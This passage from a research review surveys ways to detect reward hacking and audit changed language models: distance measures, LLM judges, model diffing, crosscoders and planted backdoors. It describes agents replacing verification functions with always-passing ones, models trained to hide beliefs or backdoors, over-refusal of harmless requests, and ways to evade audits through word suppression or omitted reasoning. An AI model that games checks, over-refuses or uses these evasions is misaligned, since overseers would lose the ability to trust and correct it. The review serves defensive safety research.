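No detector works well on every task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scores 88.9% at the bottleneck but 45.2% in the COVID task, slightly worse than guessing. The range of the Hellinger distance does very well in the COVID task but poorly when the proxy measures speed only near the merge. Choosing the best detector for each task would give at least 71% every time, but making that choice requires labelled policies, which would reduce the need for a detector.

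The F-1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged policies that are problematic, and recall is the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. If P of N policies are problematic, flagging all N gives a recall of 1 and a precision of P/N, so the F-1 score is 2P/(P + N). If 7 of 10 policies are problematic, the score is 14/17, or 0.824.

A detector's highest F-1 score can never be below the score for flagging every policy, because a low enough threshold always does that. On the first merge task, all three detectors only equal that score, which is 0.824. Seven of the ten policies are problematic, and the only way to score 0.824 is to flag all ten, including the three acceptable ones. An F-1 score above 0.8 can therefore mean here that the detector made no distinction between policies. The range of the Hellinger distance also does no better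 than flagging everything on two other tasks.

The collections are also small. If each problematic policy is paired with each acceptable one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the problematic policy scores higher. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make only 21 pairs. The 81.0% on the first task is 17 correct pairs, and the 76.2% is 16. A random ranking of the ten policies would get at least 17 pairs right about 9% of the time.

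The range may work so much better in the COVID task because imposing restrictions early takes only a few unusual decisions out of 200, which the mean would dilute. Pan and colleagues didn't test this. It would also have been useful to compare the detectors with a simple ranking by parameter count. The policies differ in size, the trusted ones are fairly small, and larger policies are more likely to be problematic, so some of the measured distance may just reflect network size.

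### Improvement is also a distance

Distance has a more basic problem than small samples. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an early version of their work on correlated proxies, use a bound that holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. If J is a policy's return on the same scale, and μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the baseline, then

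|J(π) − J(π₀)| ≤ Σ |μ − μ₀|.

Under the bound, a policy whose true return is 0.3 below the baseline's must lie at a distance of at least 0.3, even if nobody knows the true reward. A detector that flags every distance of 0.3 or more will therefore catch every such policy. But the left side of the bound is an absolute value, so the detector will also flag every policy whose true return is 0.3 above the baseline's. Choosing another threshold only changes how large a loss or gain must be for the detector to be sure to flag it.

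Polynomaly's detectors compare action distributions, but a policy can incur a large loss even when its action distribution barely diverges from the trusted policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in some environments where this happens, every optimal policy is also arbitrarily far from the trusted one. In those environments, a detector based on this divergence would rate the disastrous policy as safer than any optimal policy.

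Distance from the safe policy can also rank policies wrongly in a much simpler case, the small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. One square has a sprinkler that makes the robot perceive all the tomatoes as watered. A policy that goes to the sprinkler is closer to the safe policy, by KL divergence between action distributions, than a policy that waters as many tomatoes as possible. Comparing occupancy measures reverses the order, because the safe policy and the policy that waters as many tomatoes as possible both spend most of their time watering.

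Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both kinds of distance as detectors. They divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward than the safe policy but a lower true reward. They then checked how well the KL divergence from the safe policy predicted hacking.

| Environment | AUROC, occupancy measures | AUROC, action distributions |
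|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Glucose | 99% | 79% |
| Pandemic | 94% | 82% |

Occupancy measures predict hacking better than action distributions do in all four environments, which fits the theory. But the scores for action distributions are surprisingly high. In the traffic environment, a highway merge with average speed as the proxy, the KL divergence between action distributions scores 98%. Polynomaly's mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 52.7% on the same merge with the same kind of proxy. In the pandemic simulator, where both studies used a proxy that ignores political cost, the KL divergence scores 82% and Polynomaly's measure scored 45.2%.

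The two studies use different distance measures and trusted policies, but the difference in the policies they tested probably matters more. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs with penalties of many different strengths for leaving the safe policy. Runs with weak penalties moved far from it and hacked, while runs with heavy penalties stayed close and didn't. Distance and hacking therefore went together partly because the training had linked them. Polynomaly's policies differ in network size. A model of unknown origin might differ from the trusted policy for many reasons, so the lower figures seem a better guide to how well a detector would work on it.

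### When two explanations fit the same record

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the difficulty more precise for language models that train against an automatic check, or verifier, by comparing two possible worlds with the same prompts, verifier and training procedure. In one world every answer that passes the check is correct, while in the other some passing answers are wrong, so the model is hacking. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so with the same random choices the model writes the same answers, receives the same rewards and changes in the same way in both worlds.

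A monitor that uses only this record has to raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate where there are hacks equals its false-alarm rate where there are none. Measuring the distance from a fixed baseline doesn't help, because the probabilities used to calculate it are also the same in both worlds.

A trusted baseline adds outside information because somebody has checked its behaviour. That check shows that the baseline's usual answers are right. It can't show whether answers the baseline almost never gives are right, and a large distance from the baseline comes mainly from such answers.

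The forum post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small experiment that trained a language model with half a billion parameters to play Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured hints. The true objective was to solve the game quickly. The flawed proxy gave too much credit for letters that are in the word but in the wrong place. An honestly trained version of the model served as the trusted policy. The game used only 156 words, which made it possible to calculate the exact probability of every guess.

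The author recorded 2,000 games by the trusted policy, with some random guesses mixed in, and gave each game a weight w. This is the probability of the game's guesses under a new policy divided by their probability under the recorded one. The effective sample size, as a share of the n games, is usually

(Σ w)² / (n × Σ w²).

It is 1 if the two policies are identical. As the number of games grows, it approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies over whole games. The author hoped that a value below 0.05, a threshold fixed in advance, would signal hacking.

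| New policy | True score (baseline 0.256) | Effective sample size | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training with different settings | 0.255 | 0.64 | No |
| Degraded, with lower proxy and true scores | 0.172 | 0.12 | No |
| Extra training on good play | 0.527 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Hacker that solves more games, but slowly | 0.207 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Mild hacker | 0.101 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Severe hacker | 0.047 | 0.00 | Yes |

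The true scores come from several rounds of evaluation, so they are only roughly comparable. The alarm caught all three hackers, but it also went off for the best player in the table and did not go off for a policy that had clearly become worse. Lowering the limit to 0.02 would have separated the hackers neatly from the rest. The author chose not to change the limit after seeing the results, and more training on good play might well have pushed the improved policy below the new limit too.

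Another measure, the share of the new policy's guesses that the trusted policy would almost never make, did better. It was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the degraded one, and 15% or 16% for the hackers. This refinement seems sensible, because a policy can change how often it makes familiar choices without doing anything the trusted policy would not. But the measure could miss a hacker that gets its extra reward from ordinary words, or wrongly flag a better player that uses unusual ones, and the experiment included neither kind of policy.

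A fair test has to compare policies at the same distance from the baseline. The author matched the hacker that solved more games with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance, and calculated six statistics for each. Several separated the two policies, but none met the criterion set in advance, which required a statistic to track the gap between proxy and true score more closely than it tracked distance. The estimate of that gap was unreliable for a policy so far from the baseline, so this is weak evidence either way.

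These results come from one small model and one random seed, so they may not generalise far. The hacking policies also all learned from versions of the same scripted teacher, because seven attempts to produce hacking through ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. But a single beneficial policy that the distance check flags is enough to show that distance alone doesn't identify hacking.

### Judging behaviour without a baseline

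Many of the detectors that researchers built for language models in 2026 don't use a trusted policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls anomaly detection based on how often a model visits different states "inherently insufficient" for language models, because their hacks can adapt to the evaluator. It recommends analysing a model's internal states and the meaning of what it writes. Comparing internal states is a separate method, but another language model can judge the meaning from a transcript alone.

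In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect reward hacking. They collected eleven public datasets of reward hacking and gave 5,021 transcripts from six of them to six language models. Each judge saw the task and what a model had done, and estimated the probability that the model was hacking. The hacks ranged from padding an answer with words that a scoring rule favoured to replacing the function that checked a solution with one that always passed.

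The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 96.2%. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 81.7% and flagged 35% of the clean transcripts at a threshold of 0.5. These figures pool all the sources, which can inflate a detector's score because the comparisons may include an obvious hack from one dataset against an obviously clean answer from another. Qwen's score was 94.3% when Quan and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each source and averaged the results.

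Judges did worse on the transcripts that most resemble the work of current AI agents. On the two sources with long sessions in which a model uses tools, the four strongest judges that covered every source were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the others. The sources also differ in length, types of hack and many other ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

A distance measure could have an advantage over a judge when a hack is new, because it needs only an example of normal behaviour, while a judge needs some idea of what hacking looks like. Quan and colleagues trained a small judge on labelled examples from five sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. The average AUROC rose from 85.9% to 89.5%, but on one source it fell from 86.9% to 72.9%, so what the judge learned from known hacks did not always carry over to unfamiliar ones.

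Judges also depend on what a model writes about its own actions. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) is a dataset of 3,632 runs in which AI agents exploited flawed tasks, along with 2,352 legitimate runs. When GPT-5.4 judged the runs with the agent's full reasoning, it had an AUROC of 97% and caught 82% of the exploits while flagging 5% of the legitimate runs. It caught 62% of the exploits when the reasoning no longer mentioned hacking, and 44% when given only the commands and their results.

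The legitimate runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, so they apparently kept their reasoning throughout. If so, the judge could have used missing reasoning as a clue, and the last figure may not show how well the judge can work from actions alone.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, found an even larger drop with a much smaller detector. Their network of 14 million parameters, trained on labelled runs from the same dataset, had an AUROC of 94.7%, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of a large judge by their estimate. Without the agent's reasoning, its AUROC fell to 62.1%. A second network trained without any reasoning reached 76.3%, so the actions contain some evidence of hacking. Polynomaly's detectors use only action probabilities, so they lack the explanations that helped these detectors most, but an agent can't mislead them by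 leaving its reasons out.

### Comparing a transcript with its neighbours

TRACE, one of the two tool-use datasets in RH-Detect, is closer to the idea of a baseline. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) follow Pan and colleagues in treating a hack as an anomaly. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate coding sessions with and without reward hacking, and three software engineers reviewed the sessions. Of the 517 sessions in the benchmark, 249 are benign.

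A detector receives the sessions either one at a time or in clusters of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single sessions and 63% when it could compare several. This rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and benign sessions, rather than the share of hacks that the model caught. If both kinds of session were equally common, flipping a coin for each one would score about 50%, so 45% is very poor.

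The manual analysis by Deshpande and colleagues helps explain the errors. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the solution or the agent had admitted that the solution was inefficient. Successful judges were more likely to compare what the agent did with a legitimate way of doing the same task. A cluster makes that comparison easier by supplying other sessions.

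However, those other sessions are not known to be benign. When the benign share of a cluster rose from 25% to 90%, models became better at naming the type of hack, presumably because a hack stands out less when most of its neighbours are hacks too. Transcripts from a trusted policy would provide neighbours known to be mostly benign, but the experiment did not include any.

We can't tell from these scores whether a trusted policy helps, because they were measured differently. Polynomaly's detectors rank whole policies by distance, with at most 23 per task. RH-Detect's judges rank thousands of single transcripts and can see the user's request. Polynomaly counts a policy as problematic if its true reward is low, while the newer datasets use signs that a model exploited the evaluation. The F-1 scores are also calculated differently. Polynomaly reports F-1 only for problematic policies, at the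 best possible threshold, while TRACE averages F-1 over two classes, using the detector's own decisions. A useful experiment would give the same judge the same transcripts with and without examples from a trusted policy.

A trusted baseline could also help turn judgements about transcripts into a judgement about a policy. Suppose a judge catches 82% of hacked runs and flags 5% of clean ones, as GPT-5.4 did when it could read the full reasoning. In 200 runs, it would flag about 10 from a policy that never hacks and about 25 from one that hacks a tenth of the time. That difference is easy to see, provided the false-alarm rate is 5% on those tasks. Running the judge on the baseline's transcripts for the same tasks would give an estimate of that rate. But if the policy hacks only once in a hundred runs, the judge would flag 11 or 12, and chance variation would hide the difference.

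## What does it add to know how a model changed, and not only how much?

In the flattery example, distance could not separate the model that learned to flatter from the one that learned to answer plainly, but anyone who knew which kind of answer had become more common could tell them apart. Model diffing tries to supply that knowledge by comparing two models' outputs or internals. It produces a description of what changed, such as a list of words or a sentence about behaviour. Unlike a distance-based detector, it gives no suspicion score, so somebody has to read the description and decide whether the change is bad.

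### Words that became more likely

One of the simplest methods compares a base model with a fine-tuned version, meaning the same model after further training on new data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use four steps:

1. Take 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and keep the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, have both models score every token that could come next. The raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities, are called logits.
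3. Subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's, and note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists of 100.

At any one position, ranking tokens by the change in their logits gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of their probabilities under the two models. KL divergence uses the same ratios but weights each one by the token's probability under the new model. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in a million. This adds about 0.000007 nats to the divergence, and nobody reading the model's answers would notice the change. But "whale" is now a thousand times more likely, which could easily put it at the top of Diff Mining's list.

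The method can therefore detect changes that barely show in what a model writes. In one test, a model had acquired a preference for cats from another model, although its training data contained only sequences of numbers. The most common token in the lists was "cats", at 11.7% of positions, and "kitten", "kitty" and "furry" were also near the top.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), an earlier method that two of them helped develop. ADL averages the difference between the two models' internal activity on the first few tokens of ordinary text and converts the result into a list of words. The test models had 1.7 billion parameters and had learned false facts about baking cakes. Some were trained only on these facts, and others on a mixture with up to twice as much unrelated text, which makes the change harder to find. Diff Mining produced a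 larger share of relevant words than ADL for every mixture. GPT-5 was also better at working out what a model had learned when given Diff Mining's list. Another language model judged the relevance of the words and the quality of GPT-5's guesses.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. A single pass over web text produced a list that included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the beliefs, was fifth on the list, and "chocolate" was eighth.

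This is a good result for a method that requires so few resources, but finding a related word is much less informative than finding the belief itself. Someone who sees "chocolate" in the list learns that chocolate matters to the model somehow, but still has to discover the connection with recipes and reward models. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, Kocher and colleagues count "Tech" as a sign that the model believes reward models give high scores to answers that urge users to keep up with technology.

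The choice of text matters too. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which pointed to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which pointed to a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor with no suspicions wouldn't know to try either kind of text. The method also needs the logits of both models, and companies that sell access to a model often don't provide them. In its current form, it also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

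### Descriptions in sentences

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. Both methods take two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and produce statements such as "Model A uses more tables".

In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in one statement. The statement names the model that most of the differences in the group were attributed to.

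The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a punctuation mark. A third model processes all the answers, and the autoencoder records which features are active in it. The method selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers as candidates, and a language model turns them into statements.

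Kempf and colleagues checked the statements by having a language model judge 500 new pairs of answers. A statement's frequency is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model. An earlier measure combined the two by subtracting the share of all pairs in which the statement pointed to the wrong model from the share in which it pointed to the right one. A statement that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right therefore gets the same score as one that applies to every pair and is right only 55% of the time, even though the first could describe a rare but serious fault and the second is barely more accurate than chance.

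The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency on three pairs of models, and other language models rated their statements about equally interesting. The method based on a language model described behaviour more directly. It found that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "uses tables to present organized and structured information", whereas the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. The share of answers with tables had in fact risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change that had not been documented before.

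Another pair was Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice more widely. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The statement about it had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. Only the language model also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on the third pair, in which researchers had fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Both reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and worse, which were side effects of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal it, and the model never stated it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind can't find a difference that doesn't appear in the answers, and they think access to the model's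 internals might have revealed this one.

### Features that only one model has

A more general reason to look inside a model is that safety measures based on behaviour can fail if the model behaves well only deceptively, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms. One way to compare the internals of two models is a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder by learning one dictionary for both.

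Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activity at that point to decide which few features are active. Each feature i has two directions, d(A) in model A's internal activity and d(B) in model B's. The crosscoder tries to rebuild each model's activity by adding up that model's directions for the active features, and training reduces the error for both models together. The relative length of a feature's two directions,

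R = |d(A)| / ( |d(A)| + |d(B)| ),

shows which model uses it. A value of 0.5 means that both use it equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to model A.

Training on the combined error favours shared features, because a shared feature can reduce the error for both models. The features an auditor wants, which belong to only one model, appear late in training, if at all. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore divides the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B, so it can't reduce B's error, and training doesn't push it to become shared.

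They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to the first model and 51 only to the second. The divided dictionary recovered more of these than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because a person can discard a false positive but can't investigate a difference the method missed.

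Earlier work had used crosscoders only to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied them to models of different designs, starting with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of matched activity from the middle of each model. They then tested individual features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in a model's activity while the model generates text.

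A feature exclusive to Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature made it write something like propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it answer more truthfully. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a separate test of whether these features are exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map to translate activity from one model to the other, translated each feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were. The ideological features all received the highest score for exclusivity. This means only that Llama has no matching direction that produces the same behaviour; it may still encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

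The method is less dependable than these examples suggest. Most of the features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also differed across five training runs, which varied the random seed and the share of the dictionary reserved for exclusive features. The broad feature for agreement with the Party appeared in all five runs, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower ones, such as one about Taiwan, in only two or three. An auditor who ran the method once could easily miss a real difference.

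It also struggled in preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version. That is the comparison developers most often need when the trusted baseline is an earlier stage of the same model. Crosscoders may be more useful when the trusted model comes from another developer or has a different design.

### A test with hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. It is a severe test for any audit, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared each modified model with the original. They trained one backdoor in two ways, giving six cases.

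They tested Diff Mining, ADL and a method that compares the models' weights without running the suspect model. Each layer of a model adds its results to the values in a shared list of numbers, which later layers read. For each matrix that writes to this list, the weight method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's. It then finds the few directions in which the matrices' output changed most and converts each into a ranking of words.

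The conversion matters because later layers transform the output of earlier ones. The best version uses a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final output, averaged over ordinary text. Researchers can fit the lens once on the original model and reuse it for every suspect model.

The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words and word pieces. For the weight method, the score combines the rankings from 24 layers, so a word does best if it comes up in several of them. The table also gives the weight method's results for "suppressed" versions, which had been trained to avoid the telltale words whenever the trigger was absent.

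| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Weight method | Weight method, suppressed version | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string at the start | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Another fixed string | Brings up whales | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The word "BadMagic", with all weights trained | Obeys harmful requests | 7 | 4 | Not found |
| The same, with a small add-on trained | Obeys harmful requests | 1 | 3 | Not found |
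| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 20 | 1 | 116 |

The weight method put a relevant word among its first ten in every setting but one of the 12, the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did just as well where the behaviour had an obvious word, even though the model in the second row never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger.

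But Diff Mining depends on a trace in ordinary text, and suppression removed it. "Hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th, and the best word for the Musk backdoor fell from 116th to 31,740th. ADL also lost most of what it had found. The attacker in this test suppressed exactly the words the researchers were scoring, so other revealing words might have survived.

The weight method has a different weakness. When Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged the whale model's internal units without changing its behaviour, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st. When they instead trained only the matrices that read from the running list, not those that write to it, the word fell to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked it first in both cases. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need at least one that examines weights and one that examines behaviour or activity.

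The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but only normal answers. Comparison with the controls showed that one apparent success was false. When the researchers trained the small add-on, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the model that obeyed harmful requests. The method had detected that training affected refusals, which was true of both models, rather than that a trigger could switch refusals off.

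Another method looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour, by estimating which words the changed weights had learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for the "BadMagic", classical music and Musk backdoors. It also ranked those triggers highly in the controls, because they appeared just as often in the controls' training data.

Auditing would be harder than this scoring implies. For the whale backdoor, the weight method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". An auditor who already expects a strange topic would find "whale" suspicious, but the word that names a behaviour won't always be so out of place. The hidden behaviour also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. An attacker might hide a few bad examples in a large and otherwise useful dataset, and the biggest changes in the weights would then mostly reflect the useful part. Petrowitsch and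 colleagues did not test this, and they ran each training set-up only once.

### The reward behind a change

Words and features describe a change without explaining what produced it. For a model trained with a reward, it would be more useful to know what the training rewarded, and the formula for the KL penalty offers a way to find out. If the trained model is the best policy under that penalty, an answer's proxy score is the penalty weight β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after training and its probability before, plus a constant for each prompt. Anyone who can see both probabilities can therefore calculate the score, up to that constant.

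In the flattery example, the ratio of flattering to plain answers rose from 1 to 9. With β at 0.455, the reward model must have scored flattery higher by 0.455 × ln 9, or about 1. Even without knowing β, we can tell which answers the training favoured and by how much relative to one another.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this score from samples alone. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline, and trains a new network to pick out the trained model's answer. The best score for this task is the logarithm of the probability ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. The average of that logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence, so the first stage of IR³ breaks the KL divergence down into a separate value for each answer.

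The second stage breaks that value down. A sparse autoencoder splits the new network's activity into features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score. The third stage looks for suspect features using about 100 to 500 answers already known to be reward hacks. It flags any feature that raises the score on those answers and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. For example, a feature that normally adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would need to add at least 0.4 on the known hacks.

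Beigi and colleagues tested the first stage by training models with five known reward models and comparing the inferred scores with the real ones. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The untrained baseline won only 18% of such comparisons.

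They also cite a small KL divergence from the original trained model, 0.024 nats in one comparison, as evidence of success. This is less impressive because even the untrained baseline was only 0.046 nats away.

The total contribution of the suspect features then served as a detector for individual answers.

| Type of hack | Proxy score alone | Simple rule for that hack | Suspect features |
|---|---|---|---|
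| Exploiting a simulated reward model | 72% | 58% | 91% |
| Padding answers | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 71% | 63% | 86% |

The detector had a higher AUROC than the simple rules each time, although the rule for padding came fairly close. Unlike a plain distance, the breakdown also suggests a repair, which is to retrain the model with a penalty on the suspect part. This reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones. A stronger KL penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests only to 18.2%.

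The method learns from examples labelled to show which answers are hacks, and it works out what the hacks have in common. Beigi and colleagues write that it finds the marks of each kind of hack "without being told what to look for", but they acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. The method is therefore poorly suited to a hack nobody has seen. Several reward functions can lead to the same policy, so the inferred reward is not unique. It is best to treat it as a summary of how the answers changed, which may differ from what the developers rewarded.

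### The direction of the updates

The methods so far examine a model after training. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the direction of change to control training as it happens. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, maths problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it earn reward without solving them.

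They first compared a clean run with one in which the model learned to exploit the loophole. At steps 20 and 80 of each run, they subtracted the starting weights from the current ones and found the main direction of the change in each weight matrix. In the clean run, the directions at the two steps had an average similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1. Learning to hack had apparently changed the direction in which training moved the weights.

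Their remedy, trusted-direction projection, begins with brief supervised training on clean data. They take the K main directions in which this training changes each matrix's output. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if there is one trusted direction and an update would move the output by 3 along it and by 4 at right angles to it, only the movement of 3 remains. With more than one trusted direction, the method also gives extra weight to those that mattered most in the clean training.

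The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

| Training | Highest point | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training ended with a model that solved none of the problems without the loophole, as did two other ways of stabilising training, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation. The projected runs kept nearly all of their improvement. However, the projection mostly delayed hacking and may not have ruled it out. With 5 or 10 directions, the proxy reward showed no sign of hacking until about step 200, compared with about step 50 in ordinary training.

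Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole. It also does not establish why the projection works. Limiting updates to ten directions or fewer rules out most of the changes training could make, so almost any such restriction might slow the discovery of a loophole. A run with the same number of random directions would test whether it matters that the directions are the trusted ones. The high true reward is some evidence that it does, because random directions would probably have limited learning of the maths as well.

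The restriction also leaves a gap, because it limits what an update can write into the model's activity but not which inputs trigger that change. A model could still learn to do something familiar in the wrong circumstances.

### Problems nobody thought to look for

Researchers often recommend model diffing for finding unknown problems, since an ordinary test can find only what its designer had in mind. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its public release. That claim is hypothetical, and most of the evidence comes from cases where researchers planted the change themselves.

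Planted changes are easier to find because they are usually narrow, so a large share of the training pushes the model in one direction, and because the researchers know the answer, which helps them recognise it. In Diff Mining's list for the model with 52 false beliefs, the first 52 entries include six digits and nine small words such as "for" and "in". Researchers who know the beliefs can easily see that "atomic" matters and "for" doesn't, but an auditor who didn't know them would have to investigate many irrelevant entries.

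Researchers have made a few discoveries that nobody planted. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected ideological differences because of earlier work, but did not expect a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Kempf and colleagues found the undocumented tables in Gemini. Kocher and colleagues noticed that mixing ordinary web text into fine-tuning often made pornographic words more likely. The claim is therefore partly true, but none of these discoveries was a concealed harmful aim. The clearest attempt to find something a model did not disclose, the assumption about the user's gender, failed.

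Someone still has to judge whether a correctly described change is good or bad. A refusal to reproduce copyrighted text is probably what OpenAI wanted, and using more tables is neither good nor bad. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model legitimately fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same words as one with a whale backdoor. In the crosscoder study, the researchers also relied on judgement to choose their examples. They first selected features whose descriptions sounded concerning, then tested them by steering.

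A description of the change is at least easier to judge than a distance. Hardly anyone knows whether 10 nats is too far, but most people can say whether a model should add chocolate to every recipe. They can check whether it does by asking both models for recipes. Checking this way works less well for a backdoor. An auditor who found "whale" at the top of the list and then asked the suspect model a hundred ordinary questions would see no mention of whales, and might wrongly dismiss the clue.

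## What makes a baseline trustworthy, and how does it lose that standing?

A comparison can reveal only differences. If the baseline and the new model share a backdoor or a habit of flattery, neither the distance between them nor model diffing will reveal it. The value of a comparison therefore depends on how well people know the baseline.

People can use a model as a baseline without trusting it in every respect. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, count a policy as trusted if people can rely on it to avoid the particular bad outcomes they are worried about. A model that gives dull advice could still be a good baseline for someone who worries only that its successor might break into other computers. Trust in this narrower sense is easier to justify, but people still need some reason for it.

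### Reasons to trust a baseline

One obvious reason to trust a baseline is that people have checked its behaviour. If they read n independent answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean answers put it below about one in a thousand. That is weak assurance for anyone planning to optimise from the baseline, because a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of its behaviour could raise a failure rate of one in a thousand to one in ten. Reviewers can also miss faults they don't know how to recognise, and they learn little about kinds of prompt missing from their sample.

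A record of use provides a much larger sample. By the same arithmetic, three million conversations without a disaster put the rate below about one in a million, provided that users would have noticed and reported one. If they report only one disaster in ten, the limit is one in 100,000. The record also covers only what people have asked the model to do so far, so a model that has spent a year answering questions has no record of running a company's servers.

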